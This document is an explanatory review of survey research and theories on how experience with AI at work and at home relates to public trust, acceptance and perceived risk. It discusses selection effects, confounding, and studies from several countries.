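# Prior Experience with AI and Attitudes Toward Its Use: Exposure at Work and in Private Life

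## What counts as experience with AI, and which attitudes are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that learn from data and produce predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, software that suggests what to watch or buy next, and programs some banks and employers use to sort applications. Public opinion of AI is mixed, but people who use it tend to view it more favorably than those who do not.

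*What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a mid-2025 poll that their think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, ran with the polling company Ipsos. Among UK workers who had not used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images on request) in the past year, 56 per cent saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it every week for work.

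A poll that questions each person once can't show whether using AI made people like it or whether people who already liked it were the ones who started using it. Either could produce the same two percentages. Gilbert and Zandermann concede that the relationship is "potentially circular" but argue that it has implications for adoption "regardless of causality". That argument is hard to accept, because their advice to give new users a good first experience only works if experience changes attitudes.

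Governments and employers also assume that using AI makes people more comfortable with it. Computing's *UK workers must embrace AI or risk falling behind, warns Technology Secretary* quotes Peter Kyle, the UK's Technology Secretary in 2025, who said that most people approach AI with trepidation and that "once they start [using AI], it turns to exhilaration". He thought two and a half hours of training could bridge the skills gap. The UK government has since expanded its training drive from 7.5 million workers to 10 million, and wants them to be "confident" as well as skilled. Employee Benefit News' *'Just for show'* advises companies to build comfort by letting staff practise on their own real tasks.

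Access to AI tools does not always bring favourable attitudes, though. The software company WalkMe surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, and Fortune (2026) reported that 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. WalkMe sells products that help firms get staff to adopt software, so it benefits if the problem looks big. In Scotland, *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) found AI tools in everyday use among 130 public-sector staff whose trust averaged 4.5 out of 10.

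### Kinds of exposure

Exposure, or prior experience, means any first-hand contact with an AI system. Gilbert and Zandermann divide it into active use, where a person chooses a tool and controls it, and passive exposure, where a system's output affects a person who may not see it or have any say in it. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a maths problem is an active user. A job applicant is passively exposed if an AI program rejects their CV before a recruiter reads it, even if they never find out.

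Professional exposure is contact with AI through a job. It includes using AI for work tasks, building or studying it, and being hired, assigned work or assessed by it. A warehouse worker whose shifts come from an AI scheduling program therefore counts, even if she has never used a chatbot. Personal exposure is contact with AI in private life, such as asking a voice assistant for the weather.

Contact with AI can also be chosen, as when an accountant tries a chatbot on a tricky email, or required, as when a call-centre agent's employer insists that every reply start from an AI draft. Required use happens mostly at work, but people also have plenty of contact with AI in private life that they didn't choose. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 US adults about selections from a list of 100 uses of AI. Customer service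 without a human agent was among the five uses with which people reported the most experience.

Whether people chose to use an AI tool matters when judging whether using it changed their attitudes. Someone who chose a tool probably expected something good from it beforehand. This bias is much smaller when an employer requires the tool, though employers do not select those employees at random.

### Knowledge and seniority are different things

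Researchers often use knowledge about AI as a proxy for exposure to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked people how familiar they were with the term "artificial intelligence". Four in ten said they could explain it to others, half had a general idea, and 8 per cent were not familiar with it. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), three in ten of those who could explain the term were very optimistic about government use of AI, compared with about two in ten of those with a general idea and one in ten of those least familiar with it. These answers measure self-rated understanding, which is different from exposure. People can explain machine learning without ever having used a chatbot, or use one every day without knowing how it works.

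In a review of earlier work, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, link knowledge "as indicated by prior experience" to positive attitudes, treating knowledge and experience as one thing. One study they cite compared the US public with graduate students in computer science and analytics. Those students have had more contact with AI, but they probably also differ from the public in age, education and career prospects.

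Seniority creates a similar problem at work. The polling firm Gallup, which studied 23,717 US employees in February 2026, notes that leaders and managers more often have desk jobs full of writing, planning and analysis, which suit AI tools. Comparing heavy and light users within a company is therefore partly a comparison of managers and staff. Managers may like AI for reasons unrelated to having used it, because they often choose the tools and monitoring software is usually used on other employees.

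### Risk, benefit, trust and acceptance

Risk perception is how much harm a person expects from AI, and benefit perception is how much good they expect from it. Either can concern oneself or society, and a person's views on the two can differ. Gilbert and Zandermann note, for example, that many people who see AI as an opportunity for themselves still worry about what it will do to everyone else.

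Palm and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how worried they were about eight possible outcomes, including faked election photos and robot carers for the elderly. They asked separately whether people supported further development, whether AI's effects on areas such as jobs and healthcare would be good or bad, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. That last question, which is common in polling, doesn't distinguish people who expect great good and great harm from people who expect little of either, because both groups would score in the middle of the scale.

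Trust is confidence that a system, and the organisation behind it, will do what it should. Acceptance is willingness to have AI used for a given purpose. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two because trust may lead to acceptance but is not the same thing. In their survey of the Swiss public, they described seven decisions and asked how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". This is algorithmic decision-making, in which a computer system makes or recommends a decision about a person in place of a human official or manager. Respondents were least accepting of AI deciding on prisoner release, ending a medical therapy and hiring, and far more accepting of AI spotting fake news.

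Use of AI and acceptance of its decisions can therefore differ widely within the same population. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reports figures from the consultancy EY showing that 74 per cent of Britons had used AI recently and 14 per cent were comfortable with fully autonomous AI. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll, 40 per cent were comfortable with AI that personalises training at work and 17 per cent with AI that monitors workers. Eriksson and colleagues' respondents gave AI that sets criminal sentences without human review an average rating of 1.85 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

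These findings are consistent with each other. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ignore an answer that looks wrong and risks little by following it, whereas a prisoner cannot ignore a parole decision. Eriksson and colleagues' ratings fit this account. Across 40 personal uses of AI, those that more people saw as beneficial were rated much more acceptable. Across 40 uses by organisations, benefit had a smaller effect that could not be distinguished from chance, while uses seen as reducing accountability were rated clearly less acceptable. Someone who has found a chatbot useful has learned about its benefits, but may have learned very little about who is accountable for a wrong decision.

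### Rivals to "use changed their minds"

Self-selection means that people who already view AI favourably are more likely to use it, so users differed from non-users before they started using it. If a gadget enthusiast downloads a chatbot in its first week and her sceptical brother never does, her enthusiasm in a survey a year later will look like the result of using it.

Reverse causation is the broader idea that attitudes drive use, including after people first try a tool. Among people who have all tried one, those who come to dislike it use it less, and a survey then finds that light users are negative. Fortune described workers who had stopped using AI because they feared what would happen if it worked too well. If that description is right, their fear preceded the change in use.

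A confounder is a third factor that affects both use and attitude, and so makes them move together. Education is an obvious candidate. In the OECD's data, 42 per cent of people with less schooling were very sceptical of government AI, compared with 28 per cent of the highly educated, who also knew more about AI. Household use also rises with income, from 40.2 per cent among those earning under $25,000 to 76.7 per cent among those earning $150,000 or more, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), which draws on US Census Bureau data.

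A confounder such as education can make AI users more favourable toward AI than non-users, even if using AI changes nobody's opinion. In a hypothetical town of 200 adults, 80 of the 100 graduates use AI, and 20 of the 100 non-graduates do. Whether or not they use it, 70 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of non-graduates view AI favourably. Among the 100 users, 64 are therefore favourable (56 graduates and 8 non-graduates), compared with 46 of the 100 non-users (14 graduates and 32 non-graduates). This 18-point gap exists only because more of the users are graduates.

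The usual remedy is to compare similar people, such as graduates with other graduates, and in this town the gap then disappears. Gilbert and Zandermann adjusted for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, and weekly users were still 20 per cent more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society. Those six factors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Adjusting for them does not rule out reverse causation or account for unmeasured confounders. For example, Palm and colleagues found that people who trust science more also support AI development more, and a poll that doesn't measure trust in science cannot adjust for it.

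### How to read r and odds ratios

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, 1 means they rise together in a perfect straight line, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

Suppose people rate their experience with AI from 1 to 5 and their acceptance of it from 1 to 7. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, is 1 point for experience and 1.2 for acceptance. A correlation (r) of 0.25 means that people who are one point higher on experience are on average 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 of a point higher on acceptance. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, here about 6 per cent.

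Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.22 between people's overall experience with AI and their acceptance of its uses, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.30. The link is modest and very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but it is not by itself evidence of cause. In the invented town, AI use has no effect on opinion, yet scoring each person 0 or 1 for use and 0 or 1 for a favourable opinion gives an r of 0.18.

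When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often report an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no. In the town, the odds of a favourable opinion are 64 to 36 among users, or 1.78, and 46 to 54 among non-users, or 0.85. The odds ratio is 1.78 divided by 0.85, or about 2.1. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that users were less favourable. Users are only 1.4 times as likely as non-users to have a favourable opinion (64 per cent against 46 per cent), but readers, including quite a few journalists, take the odds ratio of 2.1 to mean "twice as likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages only when the outcome is rare.

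### Faults in the questions

Survey questions about exposure to AI are often poor. Baumann and colleagues asked Swiss respondents about ChatGPT on a single scale that mixes awareness with use. The lower answers are about having heard or read of ChatGPT, while the highest is regular use "for private and/or professional purposes", which 220 of 1,488 people chose. An office worker whose manager insists on ChatGPT and a pensioner who enjoys chatting with it would both give that answer, so no later analysis can separate them.

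Palm and colleagues asked how often people had used an AI writing tool, but offered no answer between "never" and "once a week", so someone who had tried ChatGPT only twice could not answer accurately. This group may be large. In the Swiss survey, 30.1 per cent had tried ChatGPT but did not otherwise use it, twice the share of regular users. Palm and colleagues also did not ask whether people used the tool at work or at home.

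Eriksson and colleagues worded their questions separately for personal and organisational uses, which is better, but the two wordings are not equivalent. For personal uses, people rated the statement "I personally do this". For organisational uses, they rated "I have had direct experience with this type of AI system", which both a recruiter who runs hiring software and an applicant it rejected could agree with. Organisational uses are also not the same as professional uses, since the list includes courts, hospitals and benefit offices that people deal with as private citizens.

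USAFacts reports that 57 per cent of Americans have used AI tools, but the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had. A grandmother therefore counts as a user if the grandson who lives with her does his homework with a chatbot. If such errors are unrelated to attitudes, counting non-users as users makes any real difference in attitudes between the two groups look smaller than it is.

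People who do not use chatbots can still have experience with AI. Gilbert and Zandermann define non-users as people who had not used generative AI in the past 12 months. That group would include a man who has never opened ChatGPT but has been turned down for three jobs by screening software.

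## Why experience might change attitudes, and why it might not

Even complete data on who has used AI, and how, would not explain why users like it more than non-users. Psychologists, political scientists and researchers on office computing have relevant theories, but most predate chatbots, and they disagree even about whether experience makes attitudes more or less favorable. The theories also have different implications for people who choose to use a chatbot at home, people whose employers require it, and people who encounter AI only when it makes decisions about them.

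### Usefulness and ease of use

Palm and colleagues drew partly on the technology acceptance model when they predicted that people with more experience of ChatGPT would worry less about AI. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, argued that two beliefs largely determine whether people take up a computer system. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks the system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how little effort they think it would take to use.

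Davis tested questionnaires on perceived usefulness and ease of use with 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated with people's reported current use of a program (r = 0.63) and with their predicted future use (r = 0.85). For perceived ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis's analysis suggested that ease matters mostly because an easy program seems more useful. The correlations are high, but people reported or predicted their own use, and they tend to keep such answers consistent with their opinions.

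Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, describe the model as a chain in which features of the system shape the two beliefs, the beliefs shape an attitude or intention, and the intention leads to use. Taken literally, this is a theory of self-selection, because the people who expect a chatbot to help them are the ones who use it. The original chain has no link from use back to belief, so it is an odd basis for predicting that use improves attitudes.

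TAM3, a later version of the Technology Acceptance Model, includes a role for experience. People who have never tried a system judge how easy it is to use from general feelings, such as anxiety about computers or confidence in their own skills. Once they have used it, they adjust that judgement based on how much effort it took and whether they enjoyed it. An accountant who dreads new software may think better of a chatbot after finding that it accepts plain English. A colleague who expected it to reconcile his accounts unaided may think worse of it after it repeatedly gets the totals wrong.

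Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) note in *User Acceptance of Information Technology* that Davis designed the model to predict use on the job. In the earlier tests they review, pressure from managers and colleagues affected people's intentions to use a system only when use was mandatory and they had little experience with it. Ease of use also stopped predicting intentions as experience grew. On this account, a new hire uses the company's AI tool because her boss expects it, but a few months later her intentions depend on whether it helps.

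Venkatesh and Davis (2000), in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, followed 156 people in four organisations, two of which made use compulsory. They questioned staff before a new system arrived and again one and three months afterwards. Their extended model explained 34 to 52 per cent of the variation in intentions to use the systems. This shows that the beliefs in the model predict intentions at each stage, but not that those beliefs improve with time.

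Other work on compulsory systems is less encouraging. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, studied a system that bank staff had to use and found that the model's usual relationships changed. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology*, set in Africa, found that stockbrokers came to see a required system more negatively over time. Neither study concerned AI, but both suggest that results on tools people choose may not apply to tools they are required to use.

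The model explains almost nothing about the attitudes of people whom AI is used to judge. A job applicant does not use the screening program, so its ease of use is irrelevant to them, and the program is useful mainly to the recruiter. Davis's two beliefs also leave out harm to other people. Someone could rate ChatGPT as easy to use and very useful and still worry as much as anyone about faked election photos.

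### Liking through repetition

A much simpler theory leaves out usefulness. In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, an early version of a paper published in 1968, Zajonc (1965) proposed that repeatedly encountering something is enough to make people like it more. By "mere" exposure he meant only that a person could perceive the thing, without any reward or conversation.

Zajonc drew part of his evidence from word counts. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word that most students preferred was also the more common one in print. "Happiness" appeared 761 times in the count he used and "unhappiness" 49 times. This correlation has the same weakness as a one-time poll about AI, because people may write more about what they like. Zajonc therefore also drew on experiments that varied how often people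 saw nonsense words and symbols. In a 2001 review, he described the effect as robust across cultures, species and kinds of stimulus.

Pairing each encounter with something unpleasant weakens the exposure effect. In *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974) showed 96 women students photographs of Chinese men, each for two seconds and up to 25 times. They told half the students that the men were distinguished scholars and the other half that they were criminals. Some students in each half also heard a specific field or crime, such as botany or arson, every time a face appeared.

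Students rated even supposed criminals more favorably the more often they saw them, as long as nobody named a crime with each showing. When students heard a crime named every time, the overall rating stayed roughly flat, and ratings of the men as good and honest fell. A bad first impression lowered the starting point, and seeing both groups more often did not by itself close the gap between "scholars" and "criminals." This is a reason to expect early differences between fans and critics of AI to last even after both have become quite familiar with it.

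The researchers fitted ratings to the logarithm of the number of showings plus one. On this curve, going from no showings to one adds as much liking as going from one to three, or from three to seven. If exposure to AI follows the same pattern as exposure to the photographs, the first few encounters should matter most, and a tenth year of film recommendations should add very little.

Zajonc's mere exposure hypothesis predicts the same effect at work and in private life, and for chosen and required use, provided the contacts are equally frequent and equally neutral. But few contacts with AI are neutral. Zajonc raised the same objection to studies of contact between racial groups, where people also talked and cooperated, so nobody could tell what exposure alone had contributed. Using a chatbot is a poor test of his hypothesis because the answers can be good or bad, whereas seeing its logo on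 every page of a website comes closer to testing it.

### Learning what a system can do

Experience may also change attitudes because people learn how well a system works. Unlike in the mere exposure account, attitudes should then improve after using a good tool and worsen after using a poor one. Someone who expected too much should become less favourable, and users of the same tool should end up with more similar views than they began with.

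Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, suggest that using generative AI may give people information that reassures them. They point to an earlier survey across several countries, in which workers who made more use of computers and other information technology tended to feel slightly less at risk from technology. But this may be because people in secure jobs use more technology.

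People need feedback to learn where AI fails, and some settings provide more of it than others. A programmer whose AI-written code crashes learns of the problem within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot at home about the causes of the First World War may never discover that two of the dates were wrong, and so may think better of the answer than it deserved. On that reasoning, work would often teach people more about AI's limits than private use does, though many office tasks, such as drafting a strategy memo, give no clear signal of error either. People judged by AI get the least feedback, since a rejected applicant learns the outcome but usually not whether the program scored the application correctly.

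### One feeling about risk and benefit

Powerful things are often both useful and dangerous, but Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that people who see a technology as risky usually also see less benefit in it. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) describe this inverse relationship as commonly observed. The usual explanation is that people judge both risk and benefit by their overall feeling about the technology.

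If so, learning about AI's benefits should lower its perceived risk even when a person has learned nothing about the risk. A woman whose chatbot plans a good holiday would worry less about AI in policing. A bad encounter should have the opposite effect. This would also explain how pleasant private use could soften views on uses of AI far from private life, which the technology acceptance model and learning cannot easily explain.

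Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate the risk, benefit and overall value of brief statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements. Perceived benefit and perceived risk together accounted for 96.4 per cent of the variation in value across the statements. The standardised weights were 0.710 for benefit and −0.504 for risk, so a statement one standard deviation higher on benefit scored 0.71 of a standard deviation higher on value when risk was held constant.

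The 96.4 per cent describes differences between scenarios, and differences between people follow a much less clear pattern. The heavier weight on benefit matters here because everyday use mostly shows people the benefits. But a one-time survey cannot show whether someone who discovers a benefit then lowers their estimate of the risk.

### Threats to jobs

A useful tool can also be frightening, particularly to someone who earns a living from the task it performs. Haslberger and colleagues call the standard account in political economy the "risk-insurance framework". In this account, contact with a technology makes workers feel that their job or income is less secure, which leads them to want more protection from the state, such as higher unemployment benefits, retraining or limits on the technology.

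Like the technology acceptance model, this theory assumes that people notice when AI is useful, but it predicts that the better the tool does a worker's job, the worse the worker will feel about it. The task matters more than the location. A translator who tries a chatbot at home and sees it translate a contract has reason to worry about her work, while a gardener who uses the same chatbot for recipes does not. Still, most people see AI do their own tasks mainly at work, so the theory predicts the most fear there.

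The evidence for the second step is mixed. According to Haslberger and colleagues, most earlier studies found that people who face more risk from technology are more supportive of redistribution or unemployment benefits, while results on retraining vary. The experimental evidence is weaker. In one experiment, telling people about the risks of technology raised support for slowing it down but not for compensating those who lose out. In another, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted. However, information may be too weak a treatment, since reading about automation is different from watching software do your work.

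Haslberger and colleagues, who later tested the theory on British adults, also offer a rival account. People who use AI may feel safe because they think they are ahead of other workers, yet worry about those who are behind. They would then like AI more and fear for their own jobs no more than before, but still support more social spending. Since both accounts predict this support, researchers can tell them apart by whether people become more afraid for their own jobs.

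### Bad experiences, and experiences that stay personal

Bad encounters may count for more than good ones simply because people notice them more. If a bank's program approves a loan, the customer has little reason to ask how the decision was made. If it refuses, she wants to know why, and may then discover that a computer was involved. Refusals would therefore be overrepresented among the AI decisions people remember, even if the program approved most applications. Chatbot errors can stand out in the same way, and in some experiments people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

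This account predicts the most negative attitudes among people who can't opt out of using AI. A private user can close the app after three bad answers, while the stockbrokers mentioned above had no such option. But the account gives little reason to expect negative attitudes among people whose experience has been good, including the many employees who are satisfied with the tools they must use.

Experience with AI, good or bad, may also change people's political opinions very little. Mutz (1994), in *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, examined how Americans connected their own circumstances with politics at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term. People tend to "morselize" what happens to them, treating each event as separate rather than as part of a national pattern. Using a national survey and data on media content, Mutz found that exposure to news about unemployment seemed to strengthen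 the effect of personal experience on ratings of the president. Heavy coverage also made people more likely to generalise from their own experience to the country's.

Applied to AI, this means that a man whose CV a program rejects may resent that employer without forming any view on whether governments should use algorithms. A woman who loves her chatbot may be no more willing to see algorithms used in parole decisions. Experience at home and at work should have similar effects on policy views, which depend on whether news or politicians connect the experience to the policy question. In 2024, Haslberger and colleagues described the governance of AI as not highly politicised. If coverage has since tied everyday AI to political disputes, experience should now affect policy views more than it did in earlier studies.

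### The nanotechnology test

Researchers faced the same puzzle years ago with nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls in the 2000s found that few Americans had heard of it and that those who had were mostly favourable towards it. Many commentators inferred that everyone else would become more favourable as they learned more. Pew Charitable Trusts called this the "familiarity hypothesis" in *Nanotechnology* (2008), a release about an experiment on the question.

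*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), a working paper, reports an online experiment with 1,862 Americans in December 2006. The journal Nature Nanotechnology published the experiment in 2009. Everyone read a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. About 1,500 then gave their opinion immediately. The other 350 or so first read two more paragraphs, in random order. One described benefits such as faster computers and new treatments for disease, and the other described possible dangers, including materials that might be harmful to inhale and invisible monitoring devices.

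Among people who did not get the extra paragraphs, those who had heard more about nanotechnology were, as usual, more positive about it. More than half of this group had heard nothing about nanotechnology before that day, and only 18 per cent had heard "some" or "a lot". Of those better-informed people, 81 per cent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest.

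The information did not move people towards the minority's view. On a four-point scale, where a higher score means more benefit than risk, the average was 2.66 without the extra paragraphs and 2.65 with them. People previously unfamiliar with nanotechnology averaged 2.51 either way.

The average stayed flat, but the information appeared to move people with different values in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues had used 30 questions to measure whether people favoured hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. People who favoured hierarchy and individualism scored 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. Those who favoured equality and community scored 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The second group was therefore more positive by 0.08 of a point without the information, while the first was more positive by 0.24 with it. Each condition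 included different people, but they were assigned at random, so the information probably caused the shift.

The shifts are small, and they come from about 350 readers divided among four combinations of values, with one-sided statistical tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided ones. The size of the split is therefore uncertain.

The split is not the only evidence for selection. People familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. Knowing about nanotechnology cannot have made them less worried about gay marriage, so some prior outlook probably made them both less anxious in general and more inclined to read about new technology. Kahan and colleagues found that familiarity was more common among men, white people, the better educated and individualists. In their model, an African American who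 was otherwise average had a 10 per cent chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 63 per cent for a strongly individualist white man with a PhD. On its web page *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the study, accuses commentators who take the polls to show that familiarity changes attitudes of "confusing cause and effect".

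For AI, this means that a gap of 34 percentage points between the familiar and the unfamiliar can exist even when information barely changes the average opinion. But two paragraphs provide little information compared with years of interest in a subject, so a ten-minute questionnaire doesn't fully support Kahan and colleagues' description of the link as "spurious". More importantly, their participants read about nanotechnology and did not use it. People can accept or dismiss what they read according to their values, but a chatbot that fixes a spreadsheet gives them evidence that is harder to dismiss.

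*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up by the same team, had advocates with recognisable values argue about nanotechnology. When the advocates swapped sides, people's views of the risk swapped too, and when advocates' values had no consistent link to their positions, the division in views disappeared. Values seem to have shaped people's opinions largely by influencing whom they believed. That could matter at work, where staff often hear about AI from managers whose outlook they may not share, and at home, where they hear about it from friends.

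### What each theory predicts

The table sets out what each account implies for the three kinds of contact, and a finding that would count against it.

| Theory | Private use | Work use | Being judged by AI | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology acceptance | Those who expect it to help start first; views then follow usefulness | Same, but weaker or reversed when use is required | No clear prediction | Beliefs about usefulness do not predict who takes up AI |
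| Mere exposure | Early gain in liking, then levelling off | Same, even when required | Gain only if people notice the system and the outcome is neutral | Repeated neutral contact leaves liking unchanged |
| Learning | Views move towards the tool's real quality | Same, faster where errors show | Little change without an explanation | Good and bad tools shift views equally |
| Inverse risk and benefit | Good use raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk | Same if the tool helps | A refusal raises risk and lowers benefit | Users see more benefit but just as much risk |
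| Job threat | Little change, unless AI does the person's own job | More fear and more demand for protection | More fear if a job is at stake | People who use AI on their own tasks feel no less secure |
| Bad experiences | Worse after memorable errors | Worse, especially when required | Worse after a refusal | Accepted and refused people end up with the same views |
| Disconnected experience | Opinion of the tool changes, policy views do not | Same | Same | Policy views shift without any news or politics to link them |
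| Selection by prior values | Users differ before first use | Smaller gap when use is required | Reactions split by values | AI given at random makes people more favourable whatever their values |

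## Surveys that compare people with more and less experience

Several of these theories predict that people with more experience of AI will view it more favourably, and one-time surveys usually find that they do. The size of the gap varies a lot with the question. Experienced people are much more supportive of AI's development but only a little less worried about its harms, and in one US survey they were no more supportive of AI weapons than other people.

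### ChatGPT users in the United States

Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. The company Forthright Access supplied them from its own panel to match the census on age, gender, education, region and race. The sample is not random and probably includes too many people who are comfortable online.

As the researchers predicted, people with more experience of tools such as ChatGPT worried less about what AI might do (by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale), gave more support to its further development (0.86 points), were more inclined to say that its benefits outweigh its risks (0.65 points), and expected better effects on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life (0.53 points). These differences are adjusted for other characteristics, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance.

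The size of the gaps depends on how the researchers scored experience, which the paper leaves unclear. The question offered five answers from "never" to "daily", but the results list a single item called "Used AI Tool". If 0.86 were the difference between each answer and the next, daily users would score 3.4 points above people who had never used such a tool, which is hard to believe on a scale from 1 to 7. The standard errors, which indicate how precisely a model estimates each figure, also suggest that experience was scored as a yes-or-no item. They are 0.02 or 0.03 for trust in science, a seven-point scale, and 0.07 or 0.08 for being female, a yes-or-no item. Those for experience are almost identical to those for being female. So Palm and colleagues almost certainly compared people who had used a tool with people who had not, and their figures can't show whether heavier use goes with more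 positive views.

For comparison, women scored 0.27 higher than men on worry and 0.36 lower on support. The gap between users and non-users is about the same size for worry and more than twice as large for support.

That pattern fits poorly with the idea that one overall feeling drives judgements of both risk and benefit, since users should then have been much less worried than non-users. But the worries in the questionnaire included faked election photos, over-policing and conscious robots. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails learns that it saves time without learning anything about these risks.

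### Frequency of use and trust in China

In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) at Peking University measured both whether and how much people use AI. They analysed 934 responses to an online survey they ran in December 2025. The sample was young, with an average age of 29, and two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers excluded anyone who had not heard of generative AI.

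The researchers scored trust with ten statements, such as "Generative AI tools have powerful capabilities", and reported standardised coefficients (betas), which express differences in both measures in standard deviations. The beta between trust and frequency of use was 0.31, compared with 0.18 for breadth of use (how many different things people use AI for) and 0.69 for self-rated AI literacy. These figures are adjusted for age, gender, education, employment, urban or rural residence and years of internet use.

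The link with frequency is modest, close to the correlation of 0.22 between experience and acceptance that Eriksson and colleagues found in the United States. Adding trust to the model increased the share of variation it explained by 9 percentage points for frequency and 45 points for literacy.

Lai and colleagues treated trust in AI as the cause and use as the result, while Palm and colleagues did the opposite. In a one-time survey, a standardised link between two measures comes out at about the same size whichever one the researcher treats as the cause, so a beta of 0.31 is equally good evidence for either direction.

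The much stronger link with literacy may not mean that understanding AI creates trust. People rated both their own literacy and AI in the same questionnaire, so someone who tends to agree with positive statements will score high on both. People who think they are good at using chatbots may also get better answers from them or enjoy them more.

Three of the ten trust statements are also odd measures of trust. They take the form "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs", and a person who trusts AI very little now might agree strongly. When Lai and colleagues separated the parts of the scale and held the other parts constant, agreement with these statements was associated with less frequent and less varied use. The overall beta of 0.31 therefore mixes confidence in AI with a wish for better evidence, and may understate the link between use and confidence.

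The researchers also interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, whose answers suggest why the link is not stronger. Many trusted AI for drafts, entertainment or exploratory learning but doubted it on news or specialised facts. One used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. Someone like this could use AI daily and still rate their trust in it as only moderate.

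### Before chatbots: cars, surgery, cyber defence and weapons

The most detailed study of familiarity with AI predates ChatGPT. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, as part of a large academic election survey. Respondents rated their support, from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), for four uses of AI with little or no human oversight: driving cars, performing surgery, defending computer networks, and operating weapons.

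In 2020, average support was 2.41 for vehicles, 2.37 for surgery, 2.36 for cyber defence and 2.03 for weapons. Support for surgery, cyber defence and weapons had fallen slightly since 2018. Support for vehicles had risen slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Horowitz and colleagues then scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People got up to two points for using AI at home and at work, one for recognising that services such as Netflix use algorithms to suggest films or music, and up to two for correct answers to questions about what counts as AI and machine learning. Almost two thirds scored 0 or 1, and only three people scored 5.

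More familiar respondents were more supportive in every area except weapons. The paper reports that support increased from low to high familiarity by 9 per cent for vehicles, 10 per cent for surgery and 6 per cent for cyber defence. However, the figure for vehicles appears to be a coefficient of 0.093, meaning that support rose by 0.093 points on the four-point scale for each step up the familiarity score. Someone who scored 3 would then be about 0.28 points more supportive than someone who scored 0. The paper similarly describes the gap between men and women as about 40 per cent, when the model's estimate is 0.42 points.

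When the researchers tested each part of the score separately, people who used AI at home or at work were more supportive of self-driving cars and AI surgery, and so were people who said that algorithms suggested films or music to them. Answering the knowledge questions correctly was not linked to support in any of the four areas. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the questions were too hard, which is plausible given how few people scored above 3. Even so, the contrast with China is striking, because people there rated their own literacy, and those ratings had by far the strongest link with trust.

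The exception for weapons is also less firm, because use at home or at work, taken alone, was associated with support for AI weapons. The link disappears only in the combined score. The researchers explain the exception by saying that people know such weapons from films and campaigns, not from using them. That would fit a narrow kind of learning, in which a person who likes film recommendations becomes more open to a self-driving taxi but not to a machine that decides whom to shoot.

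The paper's subtitle, *How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, refers to a second claim, that people are less favourable to AI that takes over tasks they already do themselves. The reasoning is that people lose control over a task when a machine takes it over from them, but give up nothing further if they had already handed it to somebody else.

Horowitz and colleagues tested this with ride-hailing apps such as Uber. Of the 564 people who had never used one before the pandemic, 42 per cent supported self-driving cars, compared with 62 to 67 per cent of those who had. The difference remained after adjustment for demographic factors and familiarity with AI. But people who use these apps have also shown a willingness to try new technology, so this is another comparison in which people who were already keener may have chosen to get the experience.

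Driving licences are a better test, since few people get one out of enthusiasm for technology. Licence holders averaged 2.37 for support of self-driving cars, compared with 2.52 for the 123 people without a licence. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers add that some people don't drive for health reasons, which might also affect what they want from a self-driving car.

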